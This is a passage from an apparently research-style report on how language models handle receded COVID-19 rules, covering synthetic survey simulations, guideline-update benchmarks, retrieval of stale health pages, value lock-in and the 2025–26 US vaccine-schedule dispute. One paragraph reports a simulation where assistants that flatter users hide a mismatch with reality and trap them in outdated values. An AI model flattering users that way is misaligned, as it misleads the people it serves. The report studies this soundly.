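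Part of the mismatch with the survey could come from the mix of profiles. Each model produced about 11,500 samples, which fits one sample for each of the 11,520 combinations of two genders, three races, eight income bands, three levels of education, four levels of worry, five ages and four periods. If the researchers averaged over these combinations, households earning over $200,000 counted as much as those in far more common income bands, and the totals would differ from the survey's even if every answer were realistic.

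The comparison also stops in January 2021, four months before the CDC first told vaccinated people they could take off their masks. It measures whether people intended to get a vaccine that was not yet available to them, so it can show whether a model's answers change as the pandemic progresses, but not whether they reflect the end of a restriction.

Newer work on other subjects has found similar results. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested whether six models could reproduce how countries' survey answers changed over the years. The models' predictions varied little from year to year, and when attitudes changed a lot, the models predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Naming a year in the prompt did not reliably help.

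### Supplying the models with survey answers

If a model cannot recall how attitudes changed, researchers can put real answers in the prompt. Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, using FluPaths, a RAND survey of US adults about influenza. They sorted each year's respondents into a group broadly favourable to vaccination and a group broadly unfavourable to it. They then gave each model a description of both groups and four real respondents from each, and asked it to generate 100 new respondents. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini.

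The synthetic respondents' answers to each question were distributed similarly to the real respondents' answers, with similarity scores around 0.8 out of 1 in most years. Scores were lower, mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, for how closely the relationships between a person's answers to different questions matched the real data.

Marciaga and colleagues conclude that the models' overall vaccination rates generally followed the real trend from 2017 to 2019, but their figures for separate groups show a weaker match. The table uses those figures to show the percentage-point change in the share vaccinated against flu.

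| | Favourable group, 2017 to 2018 | Favourable group, 2018 to 2019 | Unfavourable group, 2017 to 2018 | Unfavourable group, 2018 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | +18.2 | −15.7 | +11.9 | −14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.0 | −8.0 | +18.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +24.8 | −4.0 | +35.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25.0 | +4.7 | +12.5 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +11.3 | 0.0 | +19.2 | +6.2 |

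All four models reproduced the rise in both groups, but none matched the fall. The largest drop, Claude's in the favourable group, was about half the real one. Missing a decline is more worrying than missing a rise when the question is about restrictions that people stopped following.

The evidence is thin, though, because each rate seems to rest on about 50 synthetic people. That gives a standard error of around 7 points, so one model could miss a 15-point fall by chance. All four models are less likely to have missed it by chance, unless they all received the same unrepresentative examples. The examples included only four respondents per group, so one more vaccinated person could raise the vaccinated share from 25% to 50%. Prompts without the group descriptions also produced rates that were too high, which suggests the models lean towards vaccination anyway.

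Synthetic respondents also tend to be too consistent. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), Choi, Young and Ferrara gave models the profiles of real survey participants, including 708 South Koreans questioned about political rumours during the pandemic in 2020. Their prompts for an American health survey named the country and the month. Belief in a false claim was more strongly correlated with willingness to share it in the simulated answers than in people's answers, and the simulated answers depended too heavily on stated attitudes. A simulated person who worries about COVID-19 might therefore report taking every precaution everywhere, while many real people wore a mask on the train and took it off at dinner.

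### Masks in Beijing before and after the rules

In the simulation closest to the subject of expired restrictions, *From Risk Perception to Behavior*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer as Beijing residents and compared its answers with surveys from December 2020 and August 2021. The surveys covered 11 precautions, including wearing masks in lifts and in the green spaces of housing compounds. The prompts described the resident, their level of worry, the state of the epidemic and local control measures.

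The researchers counted a precaution as well simulated if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not find a difference at the 0.001 level. The test takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for example between the shares of real and simulated residents who chose 3 or less on a five-point scale. With n real and m simulated answers, the gap has to exceed roughly

1.95 × √( (n + m) / (n × m) )

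With 120 real and 120 simulated residents, the cutoff is about 0.25, so a precaution would still pass if 35% of real residents and 59% of simulated ones chose 3 or less. The test is lenient, and even more so for smaller groups within the sample.

GPT-4o passed on 8 of the 11 precautions for December 2020 without seeing any survey answers, and on 9 when the prompt included a third of the answers. In the harder task of predicting August 2021 from the December 2020 answers, it passed on 7 and failed on both kinds of mask-wearing. Chen and colleagues suggest that mask-wearing depends heavily on the circumstances and on how each community applied its rules. If so, earlier answers would predict mask-wearing less well than most other precautions.

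They then simulated December 2022, when China dropped most of its controls. The prompt described a highly contagious variant with a low death rate and listed every local measure as cancelled. Average concern was 3.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.16 and 3.73 in the two surveys. Scores for most precautions fell. The score for avoiding frozen food, for example, dropped from 3.61 in the first survey to 2.99, but the score for disinfecting drains rose from 3.31 to 3.54.

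GPT-4o's simulated residents relaxed most precautions when told in the prompt that the rules had ended. Nobody has checked how much real residents relaxed theirs, because the survey data end 16 months earlier. The last step also compares real residents with simulated ones, so the small drop in concern from 3.73 to 3.62 could come from that switch alone.

### Staying at home when the prompt describes an outbreak

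In other simulations, models also changed their answers when the prompt described the conditions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate daily movements for 100 Tokyo residents, based on places they had visited in 2019, in *Large Language Models as Urban Residents*. They then added a short notice to the prompt that a pandemic was under way and that the government had asked residents to postpone travel and events and to work from home. Simulated outings fell, and their times and places came closer to real records from 2021. Without the notice, the simulated residents had gone out much as before.

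*The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fictional 15-day outbreak based on a phone game that students and staff had played at a university in Baghdad. Each day, every simulated player chose between quarantine, which was safe but earned only 5 points, and staying active, which earned 10 or 15 points but risked infection. The prompts included the number of people nearby with symptoms and health beliefs taken from the real players' questionnaires.

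In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers also told each player that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom. On an average day at the start, 3.5% to 5.8% quarantined. The share peaked on the sixth day at 58.5% to 64.6% and then declined. The choice of country made no significant difference, but runs that named no country went differently. The prompt did not describe attitudes in any of the four countries, so naming one may have given the model too little information.

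The strongest predictor of quarantine was how severe a player thought the disease would be. Each extra point of perceived severity raised the odds of quarantine by about 39%. Players' beliefs explained little of the variation overall, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of how much a set of predictors explains) of 0.055, against 0.072 for the human players. That both figures are low does not mean that the same kinds of people stayed at home in both groups. Ferencz and colleagues ran each model only once, and warn that post-training may lead models to favour the approved answer, quarantine, when many people are ill.

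In their follow-up, *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models whether simulated residents of San Francisco and Atlanta would get tested and report symptoms of a new flu in 2030. The prompt described a death rate of about 1%, deaths almost entirely among people over 75, many infections without symptoms and a two-week quarantine. This closely resembles early accounts of COVID-19, so the answers may draw on text from 2020 even though the prompt is set in 2030. Income and education affected the simulated reporting rates more than the choice of model or the wording of health messages did.

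In these simulations, describing the conditions changed the models' answers more reliably than naming a year or country did. A user who says that the mask order has ended is therefore likely to get a better answer than one who gives only the date, but a user who already knows the order has ended has less need to ask.

### Surveys that cover the end of the restrictions

Researchers already have data for a direct test. *A mathematical model of vaccine hesitancy* (2025) uses a US survey of about 40,000 people a day that included questions on masks. It ran from April 2020 to June 2022, a period that includes the end of the travel mask order. COVIDPaths, the successor to FluPaths, ran surveys twice a year from winter 2022 to summer 2025, with questions on masks and distancing.

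Marciaga and colleagues leave COVIDPaths to future work. A researcher could describe each survey period to a model without giving the share of people who still wore masks, ask the model to estimate that share, and compare the estimated changes between periods with the real ones. The flu results suggest paying most attention to the periods in which the real share fell.

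## Giving a model the current guidance: a test from November 2026

The most direct way to tell a model about current conditions is to supply the current guidance in the prompt or through a web search. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, using medical advice that had changed within the previous nine months. They report averages over 140 medical topics, so applying their results to COVID-19 rules is an inference.

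### How the test worked

The cases come from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that doctors consult on diagnosis and treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, compared its US editions from December 2025 and September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 topics between the two, 140 of them in ways that changed what a doctor should do. One of Google's Gemini models listed the changes, and a second round of checks removed any that affected only the wording. The model then wrote 630 patient cases in which the old and new editions lead to different decisions.

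One case describes a 57-year-old man with mildly high blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The older guidance reserved drugs for patients with a risk of at least 10%, so he would only have changed his diet and habits. The newer guidance lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should also start medication. The outdated answer is the less cautious one here, so the test measures whether a model keeps up with changes of any kind, not only the end of restrictions.

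The researchers tested two small models (Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash Lite) and five versions of the larger Gemini Flash, from 3 to 3.8. Each model answered each case five times under four conditions. In the search condition, the model wrote its own queries and received the top two Google results for each before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers on a four-level scale, using a checklist for the changed recommendation. Adherence is the share of answers at the top level, which covers the recommended plan and equally appropriate alternatives.

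| Condition | What the model received | Average adherence |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The patient case | 70.9% |
| Web search | The case and search results | About 75.5% (4.6 points more) |
| Revised edition | The case and the full current article | About 85.9% (15.0 points more) |
| Superseded edition | The case and the full old article | Well below 70.9%, for every model |

Search improved results less than a third as much as the revised edition did. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return older sources. The last row shows that the models tend to follow the text they receive even when it is out of date.

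The 70.9% may overstate how many of the changes the models had learned. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examined 20 cases in which models followed guidelines published after the models' release. Some of the new guidelines had kept recommendations from earlier versions, and some recommended actions required no new knowledge. Bergamaschi and colleagues reduced the problem of unchanged recommendations by building their cases around changes, but a reference work can also lag behind the guidelines it summarises. The blood pressure threshold comes from a 2025 guideline, so a model could have learned it before BMJ revised its article.

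Gemini models also listed the changes, wrote the cases and graded the answers, which could favour Gemini's way of answering. The grader matched doctors' ratings on 178 of 200 answers, but those answers came from a different set of cases. The researchers call for independent checks on the recently revised topics and for tests of larger models and other companies' models.

### Advice from the wrong country

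The same paper tests 731 pairs of cases in which the US and International editions of *BMJ Best Practice* give different advice. In one pair, a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes but a low risk of heart disease. The US edition recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but the International edition does not routinely recommend one at her level of risk.

| | US cases | International cases |
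|---|---|---|
| No help | About 69% | About 58% |
| Web search | About 69% | About 62% |
| Matching regional edition | 82.4% | 77.0% |

The first two rows come from the differences reported in the paper. Search helped on the international cases but made almost no difference on the US ones, probably because the models had already learned US practice well. Even with the matching edition, the models scored 5.4 points lower on average on the international cases.

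The prompts named the patient's country, so missing location information did not cause the gap. Models sometimes used British terms, such as the 999 emergency number, while applying criteria more typical of the US. COVID-19 answers could have the same fault. For example, a reply to someone in Manchester might mention the NHS but give the CDC's isolation advice, and the British wording would make the mistake harder to notice.

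### Why the right document is not always enough

About 14% of answers fell short even when the model had the revised article. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this kind of failure in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. For each of 1,709 changes in guidelines, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. A second model judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and applied the new guidance in full.

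OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave a clinically correct answer to 91.6%, but it fully applied only 77.9%. The last measure is strict, since an answer can fail it by leaving out a condition that limits who the advice covers.

The researchers examined the 12 kinds of change in detail for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It fully applied 72.0% of removed recommendations but only 41.1% of those that a new recommendation had replaced. No other two kinds differed significantly on that measure, and the overall variation among the 12 could be due to chance. Outdated content was more common when a guideline had changed the strength of its advice (10.7% of answers) than when it had added something new (3.0%).

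COVID-19 guidance changed in both of the harder ways. New isolation advice replaced the old advice in 2024, and the travel rules on masks and tests became recommendations, which resembles a change in strength. A model with the correct page in its prompt could therefore still write that passengers must wear a mask, or add the old five days of isolation to the newer advice.

Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%. It did not significantly raise the share that fully applied the change, which went from 58.5% to 59.3%.

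The length of the document also matters. On a separate set of 3,200 cases, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 92.4% adherence with the whole relevant article and 96.2% with a condensed version of only the applicable section. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 77.5% and 86.1%. A long article covers many groups of patients, and the model can apply advice meant for a different group. A CDC page covering travel, schools and people at high risk could lead to the same mistake.

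### Old guidance that is still online

Health agencies have removed much of their pandemic guidance from their main websites. Government Executive (2023) reported that CDC cut its COVID-19 site from more than 4,000 documents and pages to about 980 in July 2023. CDC (2024) reported that it reduced the content of its whole website by over 65% when it relaunched the site in 2024. Some old addresses now lead to a replacement page and others to a "Page Not Found" notice.

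Much of the old text is still available elsewhere. CDC keeps earlier versions of key pages in an archive indefinitely, with a warning that they may be out of date. A separate CDC archive holds daily copies of the entire COVID-19 site since 30 July 2021. The archive also includes newer material, such as CDC's background to the March 2024 guidance, which an ordinary web search can return.

State and county governments have handled their old COVID-19 pages differently. In New York, Tompkins County removed its page and now sends readers to the CDC, while Onondaga County put an archive notice at the top of its site but left the old instructions below it, including "If you test positive, immediately isolate yourself". California's public health department (CDPH) still had its *Face Coverings Questions & Answers* online in June 2026, under a notice that it is no longer in effect.

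A March 2026 copy of the Virginia Department of Health's *COVID-19 Resources* page still linked mask advice to CDC's community levels. CDC stopped calculating those levels on 11 May 2023, according to the California page. A chatbot that relied on the Virginia page could tell a user to check the local level before deciding whether to wear a mask.

A notice helps only if it reaches the model. Search tools often give a model short extracts instead of whole pages, as the one in Bergamaschi and colleagues' test did. An extract from the middle of Onondaga County's site could include the instruction to isolate but not the notice above it. This problem did not arise when the researchers took condensed sections from an article they knew to be current.

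A model may still answer wrongly if it finds the right page along with old ones. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, tools for searching the medical literature and other sources. Across 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed, accuracy on the current guidance changed by −3.15 to +5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the tool. In one failure that the researchers describe in detail, the tools found the correct guideline, but a general web search added other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

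### When search does more harm than good

Bergamaschi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how good a search has to be. Suppose that each search returns either the current guidance or the superseded guidance, and that the model then does as well as it did when the researchers supplied that edition. If q is the share of searches that return the current guidance and S is the adherence with the superseded edition, search breaks even with no search when

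q × 85.9 + (1 − q) × S = 70.9

The paper gives S only as well below 70.9. If S is 50, for example, the break-even share is q = (70.9 − 50) / (85.9 − 50), or about 58%. If S is 40, it is about 67%. A search that found the current guidance less often than the break-even share would make the answers worse on average. These figures are rough because real searches also return mixtures of old and new pages, or pages with no relevant advice.

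Search raised average adherence across the 630 medical cases, so it was above the break-even point. COVID-19 questions may be harder, because so much old mask and isolation advice is still online. But the end of the travel mask order received heavy news coverage, which makes a current answer easy to find. A question about a county's old isolation rules would probably be riskier than one about masks on planes.

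The models in the test searched every time. A chatbot that decides whether to search could skip searching when a question gives no hint that the answer has changed. For example, "Do I still need a test to fly to New York?" contains such a hint, but "How can I avoid COVID-19 at a family dinner?" doesn't. ChatGPT's cutoff warnings in 2023 seemed to depend on such hints. If searches do too, general advice would be the most likely to come from old training text.

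### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stating today's date | The model may choose the newer of two rules it has learned | It adds no information about changes after the training text ends |
| Web search | It can supply recent changes and links that users can check | It can return old pages, and the model may not search |
| Supplying the current page | It gave the largest gain in the 2026 test | Someone has to know which page is current, and the model may apply it incompletely |
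| Retraining on newer text | It changes the answers the model gives without any help | The model starts to go out of date again, and the older text usually remains in its training data |

Stating the date is the simplest remedy, but Guan and colleagues found that models rarely matched guidance to the right period. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline at that time. An ideal model would change its answer in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases and was inconsistent in 78.2%. The percentages suggest there were only about 55 cases, so GPT-5 probably got two entirely right. In another 12.7%, it answered from the newest guidance whatever year the question named. That would be harmless for a user asking about today but wrong for one asking about the rules in 2020.

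Retraining made masks less prominent in the quarterly Twitter models, and fine-tuning moved Llama 2's answers closer to 2022. But a later cutoff helps less than it may seem. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping sharply at the cutoff. They suggest that established guidelines appear more often in training text because writers have had longer to cite them. A model whose text ended in mid-2024 might therefore be less accurate about CDC's new isolation advice than about the five-day period it replaced.

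Supplying the current page is most practical for an organisation that runs its own chatbot, because it controls the pages and knows which ones it has withdrawn. A developer of a general chatbot has to rely on search. Bergamaschi and colleagues recommend search systems that favour current sources from the user's region. For COVID-19 rules, such a system would also need to include each page's date and any archive notice with the extract.

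## Whether a model should follow a norm that has receded

A developer who gives a model the agencies' current guidance still has to decide whether the model should simply pass it on. Most people appear to have stopped wearing masks, but some still have good reason to want visitors to wear one. Official advice can also be challenged in court, so the newest version is not always the one in force.

### Value lock-in

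In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) warn that a model trained on text from one period can fix that period's norms in place, which they call value lock-in. Their examples are of social progress, such as writers no longer calling doctors and lawyers "he" by default, and many people now using "queer", once a slur, for themselves. A model that kept the older usage could slow such changes, because people may adopt its wording and later models may then learn from what they write. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers must keep updating a model with newer and broader text unless they mean it to represent one community at one time.

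Mask rules fit this argument only partly. Governments introduced them as emergency measures and expected to remove them, so people who dropped their masks in 2022 had not necessarily changed their values. Someone who wanted to avoid serious illness without unreasonable restrictions could have supported the mandate in 2021 and opposed it in 2023, because vaccines and earlier infections had lowered the risk. A model that repeats the mandate is usually wrong about current circumstances rather than people's values.

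In the same part of the catalogue, Weidinger and colleagues also argue that models which reproduce common norms exclude people who live outside them. In 2021 an American who refused to wear a mask on a train was outside the norm, but by 2023 the person outside it was more likely to be the one still wearing a mask. Updating a model to match the majority could therefore leave out people who still take precautions because they are ill.

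### Simulating assistants in a changing society

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modeled the lock-in problem mathematically. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and represented each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point, the environment, represents the values that work best under current conditions. It drifts slowly, with occasional jumps that the researchers call shocks.

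Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it at every step:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

Here V is the user's actual values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and λ is the learning rate. With λ at 0.1, the new picture is 90% the old picture and 10% the user's current values. The user's values also change through random exploration, the influence of friends, experience of the environment, and the influence of the assistant, which pulls them towards its picture with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" and acknowledge that this usage is not standard.

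When the environment moves at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing behind it by a fixed distance:

distance behind = speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the paper's default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind the environment. Without the assistant's pull the figure would be 20 steps, and with α at 0.5 it would be 120. The assistant's picture trails the user by another ten steps whatever the value of α.

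Strongly aligned pairs coped worse with sudden changes. Tomašev and colleagues moved the environment by 0.8 units and counted the steps until the users' average benefit returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α increased, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5 units, users with α at 0.1 suffered a sharp loss and recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 remained stuck. They also kept using their assistants, because users in this model give up an assistant only when it stops matching them, even if it no longer matches the world. The researchers call this a trust trap, and they show that an assistant that hides the mismatch by flattering its user makes the trap harder to escape.

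They let α fall while a user is far from the environment and return to normal afterwards. That alone was not enough, because the assistant's picture stayed near the old values and later pulled the user back. Raising λ at the same time largely solved the problem.

The simulation contains no language model and no data about people, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions. A very important one here is that the environment always moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a society can also move towards something harmful, and attachment to older values might then protect people. The remedy also requires a way to measure how far a user is from the environment. For COVID-19 there was no single point to measure from, because rules, recommendations and practice changed at different times.

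### Two years of a norm, then none

A small illustration shows how the updating equation would treat a norm like masking. It is this report's own and uses only that equation, leaving out the assistant's pull on the user. Let V be 1 while the norm holds and 0 after it ends, and suppose that it holds for 24 months, roughly from April 2020 to spring 2022. The assistant starts with no picture of the norm (M = 0) and updates once a month with λ = 0.05. After n months of the norm,

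M = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

so M is 0.71 when the norm ends. Every month after that, M shrinks by 5%, and a year later it is 0.71 × 0.95¹² = 0.38.

| Months since the norm began | Actual norm | Slow updating (λ = 0.05) | Faster updating (λ = 0.2) | Frozen at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 24, just as the norm ends | 1, then 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
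| 48 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Eighteen months from April 2020 is the end of September 2021, the training cutoff of the first ChatGPT models. A model frozen then stays at 0.60 for as long as people use it. The slowly updating assistant is worse at first because it keeps absorbing the norm for six more months, but it falls below the frozen model about three months after the norm ends. A faster-updating model is better a year later, though it would also quickly drop a precaution that people had abandoned by mistake.

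These numbers don't measure how likely a chatbot is to recommend a mask, but they suggest a problem that updating the training text would not solve. Many assistants now store notes about their users. An assistant that noted in 2021 that a user avoids indoor restaurants could keep planning around that preference. The note is out of date if she was following the rules, but it may still be right if she has a weak immune system.

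### Three ways to answer

A developer could have a model follow current rules and practice by default. Weidinger and colleagues' call for continual updating supports this, and so does the simulation, as long as the change is reasonable. This default also suits most users, who ask about a flight or a dinner and want to know what applies now. But common practice reflects the average person's risk, so it offers little guidance for someone at much higher risk.

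A model could instead keep recommending precautions, because the disease outlasted the mandates. PhillyVoice's *Who should get flu, COVID or RSV shots this fall?* (2026) reports that COVID-19 caused 140,000 to 240,000 hospitalisations and 15,000 to 42,000 deaths in the United States the previous fall and winter. Strether, the blogger who graded two chatbots in April 2023, argued that a healthy group is not necessarily safe, because people without symptoms can infect someone who then visits a person at high risk. He also complained that Bing's phrase "high risk of severe illness" was too vague and should at least have named immunocompromised people.

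A model with fully current information could still recommend masks for the reasons he gives. The best reply is that COVID-19 is not exceptional by these numbers. Flu caused 390,000 hospitalisations and 24,000 deaths in the same season, according to PhillyVoice, and few Americans ever wore a mask to a family dinner because of flu. Also, if a chatbot recommends every precaution to everyone, users can't tell when one matters and may ignore the advice when it does.

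A third approach is for the model to state the rule, the recommendation, the practice and the evidence separately, and let the user choose. CDC has a comparable arrangement for some vaccines, called shared clinical decision-making. Murphy (2026), a federal judge, quotes the agency's definition in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The default for a routine recommendation is to vaccinate everyone in the group unless there is a medical reason not to, while shared decision-making has no such default and the patient and clinician decide together.

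The objection is that removing the default changes what people do. *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, a commentary from the Arizona Public Health Association, notes that insurers still covered vaccines after officials moved them into the shared category. But it argues that the shared category weakens the effects of routine recommendations, which make vaccination normal, guide doctors and keep uptake high. A chatbot that lists four kinds of fact and recommends nothing could have the same effect, since many users would probably conclude that precautions are unnecessary.

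### A visit to a relative in cancer treatment

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he will visit his sister next weekend and that she is having chemotherapy, which can weaken the immune system. He asks whether he should do anything about COVID-19.

| Approach | Likely answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow current rules and practice | No rule applies to a private home, few visitors wear masks now, and he should stay away if he is ill | It gives a high-risk patient the advice that suits an average household |
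| Keep recommending precautions | He should test beforehand, wear a well-fitting mask and open the windows | It would give the same answer if his sister were healthy |
| Separate the facts | No law requires a mask, health agencies give specific advice for people at high risk, most visitors do without, and people can spread the virus before they feel ill | It is longer, and he may be choosing a risk that his sister would bear |

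The advice to stay away if ill is still current, but it doesn't cover the whole risk, because people can be infectious before their symptoms start. He could feel well on Saturday and still infect her. A test or a mask could reduce that risk, so the more cautious answer is better for this visit even though no rule or common habit supports it.

An answer that separated the facts would lead him to the same conclusion if it connected them to his sister. It could first say that precautions are worth considering because of her treatment, then explain that the choice is not a legal matter. This keeps a default but bases it on her condition. The answer should also suggest that he ask her, because in shared decision-making the person at risk decides. She may prefer a hug to a mask, or her doctors may have told her that her white blood cell count will be at its lowest that weekend.

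The approaches differ more when the request doesn't mention the illness. If a user asks only how to prepare for a weekend at his sister's, a chatbot that follows current practice would talk about trains and presents, which is right for most people who ask. One that always recommends precautions would bring up masks, which most users would find odd. A chatbot that separates the facts would first have to decide whether COVID-19 belonged in the answer. It could ask whether anyone in the house is at higher risk, but asking every time would be as tiresome as the mask advice.

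A cancer centre may have its own mask policy, so a chatbot that told a man no mask rules remained could be wrong about the ward where his sister receives treatment, even if it was right about her home.

### The 2025 dispute over vaccine recommendations

Following current guidance assumes that everyone agrees on what it is. For US vaccine advice, that stopped being true in 2025.

CDC bases its vaccine schedules on the work of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts. On 27 May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. According to Murphy's ruling, CDC carried out only part of the order. It removed the recommendation for pregnant women but replaced the routine recommendation for children with shared decision-making. The government did not dispute that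 nobody had consulted ACIP. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the panel and began appointing replacements, who then voted for further changes.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the May order, the new panel, three of its votes, and a January 2026 memo that revised the childhood schedule (Georgetown CCF, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). On 16 March 2026 Murphy granted part of their request. He ruled that the new panel and the January memo probably broke the law, and suspended both while the case continues.

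| Date | Change | After the March 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CDC drops the COVID-19 vaccine recommendation for pregnant women and makes it a shared decision for children | Accounts differ |
| September 2025 | ACIP votes to make COVID-19 vaccination a shared decision for adults and children | Suspended |
| December 2025 | ACIP votes to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | Suspended |
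| January 2026 | The memo cuts the vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 | Suspended |

It is unclear whether the ruling also overturned the May order. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), an announcement by the groups that sued, says it did. Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, a law firm's summary, lists only the memo, the appointments and the panel's votes. The introduction to Murphy's ruling names the panel and the January changes as the likely violations and does not name the May order.

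More recent text can mislead a model, as the hepatitis B recommendations show. A model with text only up to November 2025, if asked in April 2026 about a newborn whose mother had tested negative, would have given the routine recommendation, which the ruling had restored. A model with text up to January 2026 would have given the panel's December change, which was no longer in effect. Unlike with an expired restriction, the older recommendation was the one in force.

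The ruling also makes it harder to separate a recommendation from a rule. The government argued that the schedules were only recommendations and did not bind the states. Murphy replied that insurers must cover recommended vaccines at no cost, that some Medicaid and veterans' benefits depend on the schedules, and that the schedules affect doctors' legal liability. Someone asking whether the CDC recommends a vaccine may want to know whether she will have to pay for it.

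Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, report the government's position that ACIP is "purely advisory" and that Kennedy could change the schedule without its vote. If the appeals court agrees, the newer text could take effect again. Murphy's decision was also about procedure, and the AzPHA commentary notes that he did not rule on whether the changes were scientifically sound. A chatbot that cited the ruling as proof that the older advice was medically correct would therefore overstate it.

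Even specialists were unsure of the official position on COVID-19 vaccines. *Vaccines in Limbo After Court Halts Advisory Panel* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, quotes a former CDC official who thought one could argue either way, because the vaccine was on the schedule but the earlier recommendations were for the 2025–26 version. The health insurers' trade group had pledged coverage until the end of 2026 for every vaccine the panel recommended as of 1 September 2025. In late September, Stobbe's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (2026) reported that decisions on vaccine recommendations had stopped.

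CDC may since have changed its page. *In Shadow of Pending Lawsuit, CDC Again Recommends COVID Vaccines for Infants* (tuzarapost, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the vaccines, reports that CDC went back to its July 2025 advice because of the ruling. It says the agency recommends the vaccine for all adults and for children with seriously weakened immune systems, and leaves it to shared decision-making for other children. The newsletter is a weak source, but the advice it lists is plausible. CDC adopted shared decision-making for children after the May order, so it may have treated the September vote as suspended and the May change as still standing. The newsletter adds that this advice is broader than the Food and Drug Administration's approvals, which for people under 65 cover only those at high risk.

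Medical societies had meanwhile published their own advice for 2026–27. PhillyVoice lists four, including the pediatricians' academy, that recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all adults, pregnant women, immunocompromised people and young children. The dispute matters less for the man visiting his sister, because the societies and CDC, if the newsletter is right, both recommend the vaccine for him and for her. They do disagree about pregnant women and healthy toddlers.

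The newest official text is a reasonable default only if it is still in force, which a chatbot can check by looking for a later ruling or withdrawal notice. Disagreement between CDC and medical societies about what to recommend is harder to handle. The societies have the expertise but not the legal authority, and a developer who ranked either above the other would be taking a side. When they disagree, the chatbot can say who recommends what, since when, and whether a court has intervened. Its answer still needs to begin with the part that applies to the user, so that she knows whether to book an appointment.

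### How developers set the default

A model's default position comes largely from post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models acquire their positions on contested questions. They trained four versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on example answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was supportive, opposed or neutral.

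The example answers had a large, early effect. When the smallest Llama model learned from the real conversations in WildChat, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, barely became more neutral and gave more supportive replies. Later training on human preferences usually had less effect, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard collections tend to take the same position, so comparing them teaches the model little about which position to take.

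They left out purely factual questions and did not ask about health. Retrieval can help a model answer the factual question of whether a mask order is in force. Deciding whether to suggest a mask anyway to a man visiting his sister is closer to the questions they studied. If their result carries over, a developer who wants a model to adjust its advice to the person at risk would need to train it on example answers that do so. Training on a collection such as WildChat would instead pass on whatever advice about masks GPT-3.5 tended to give.
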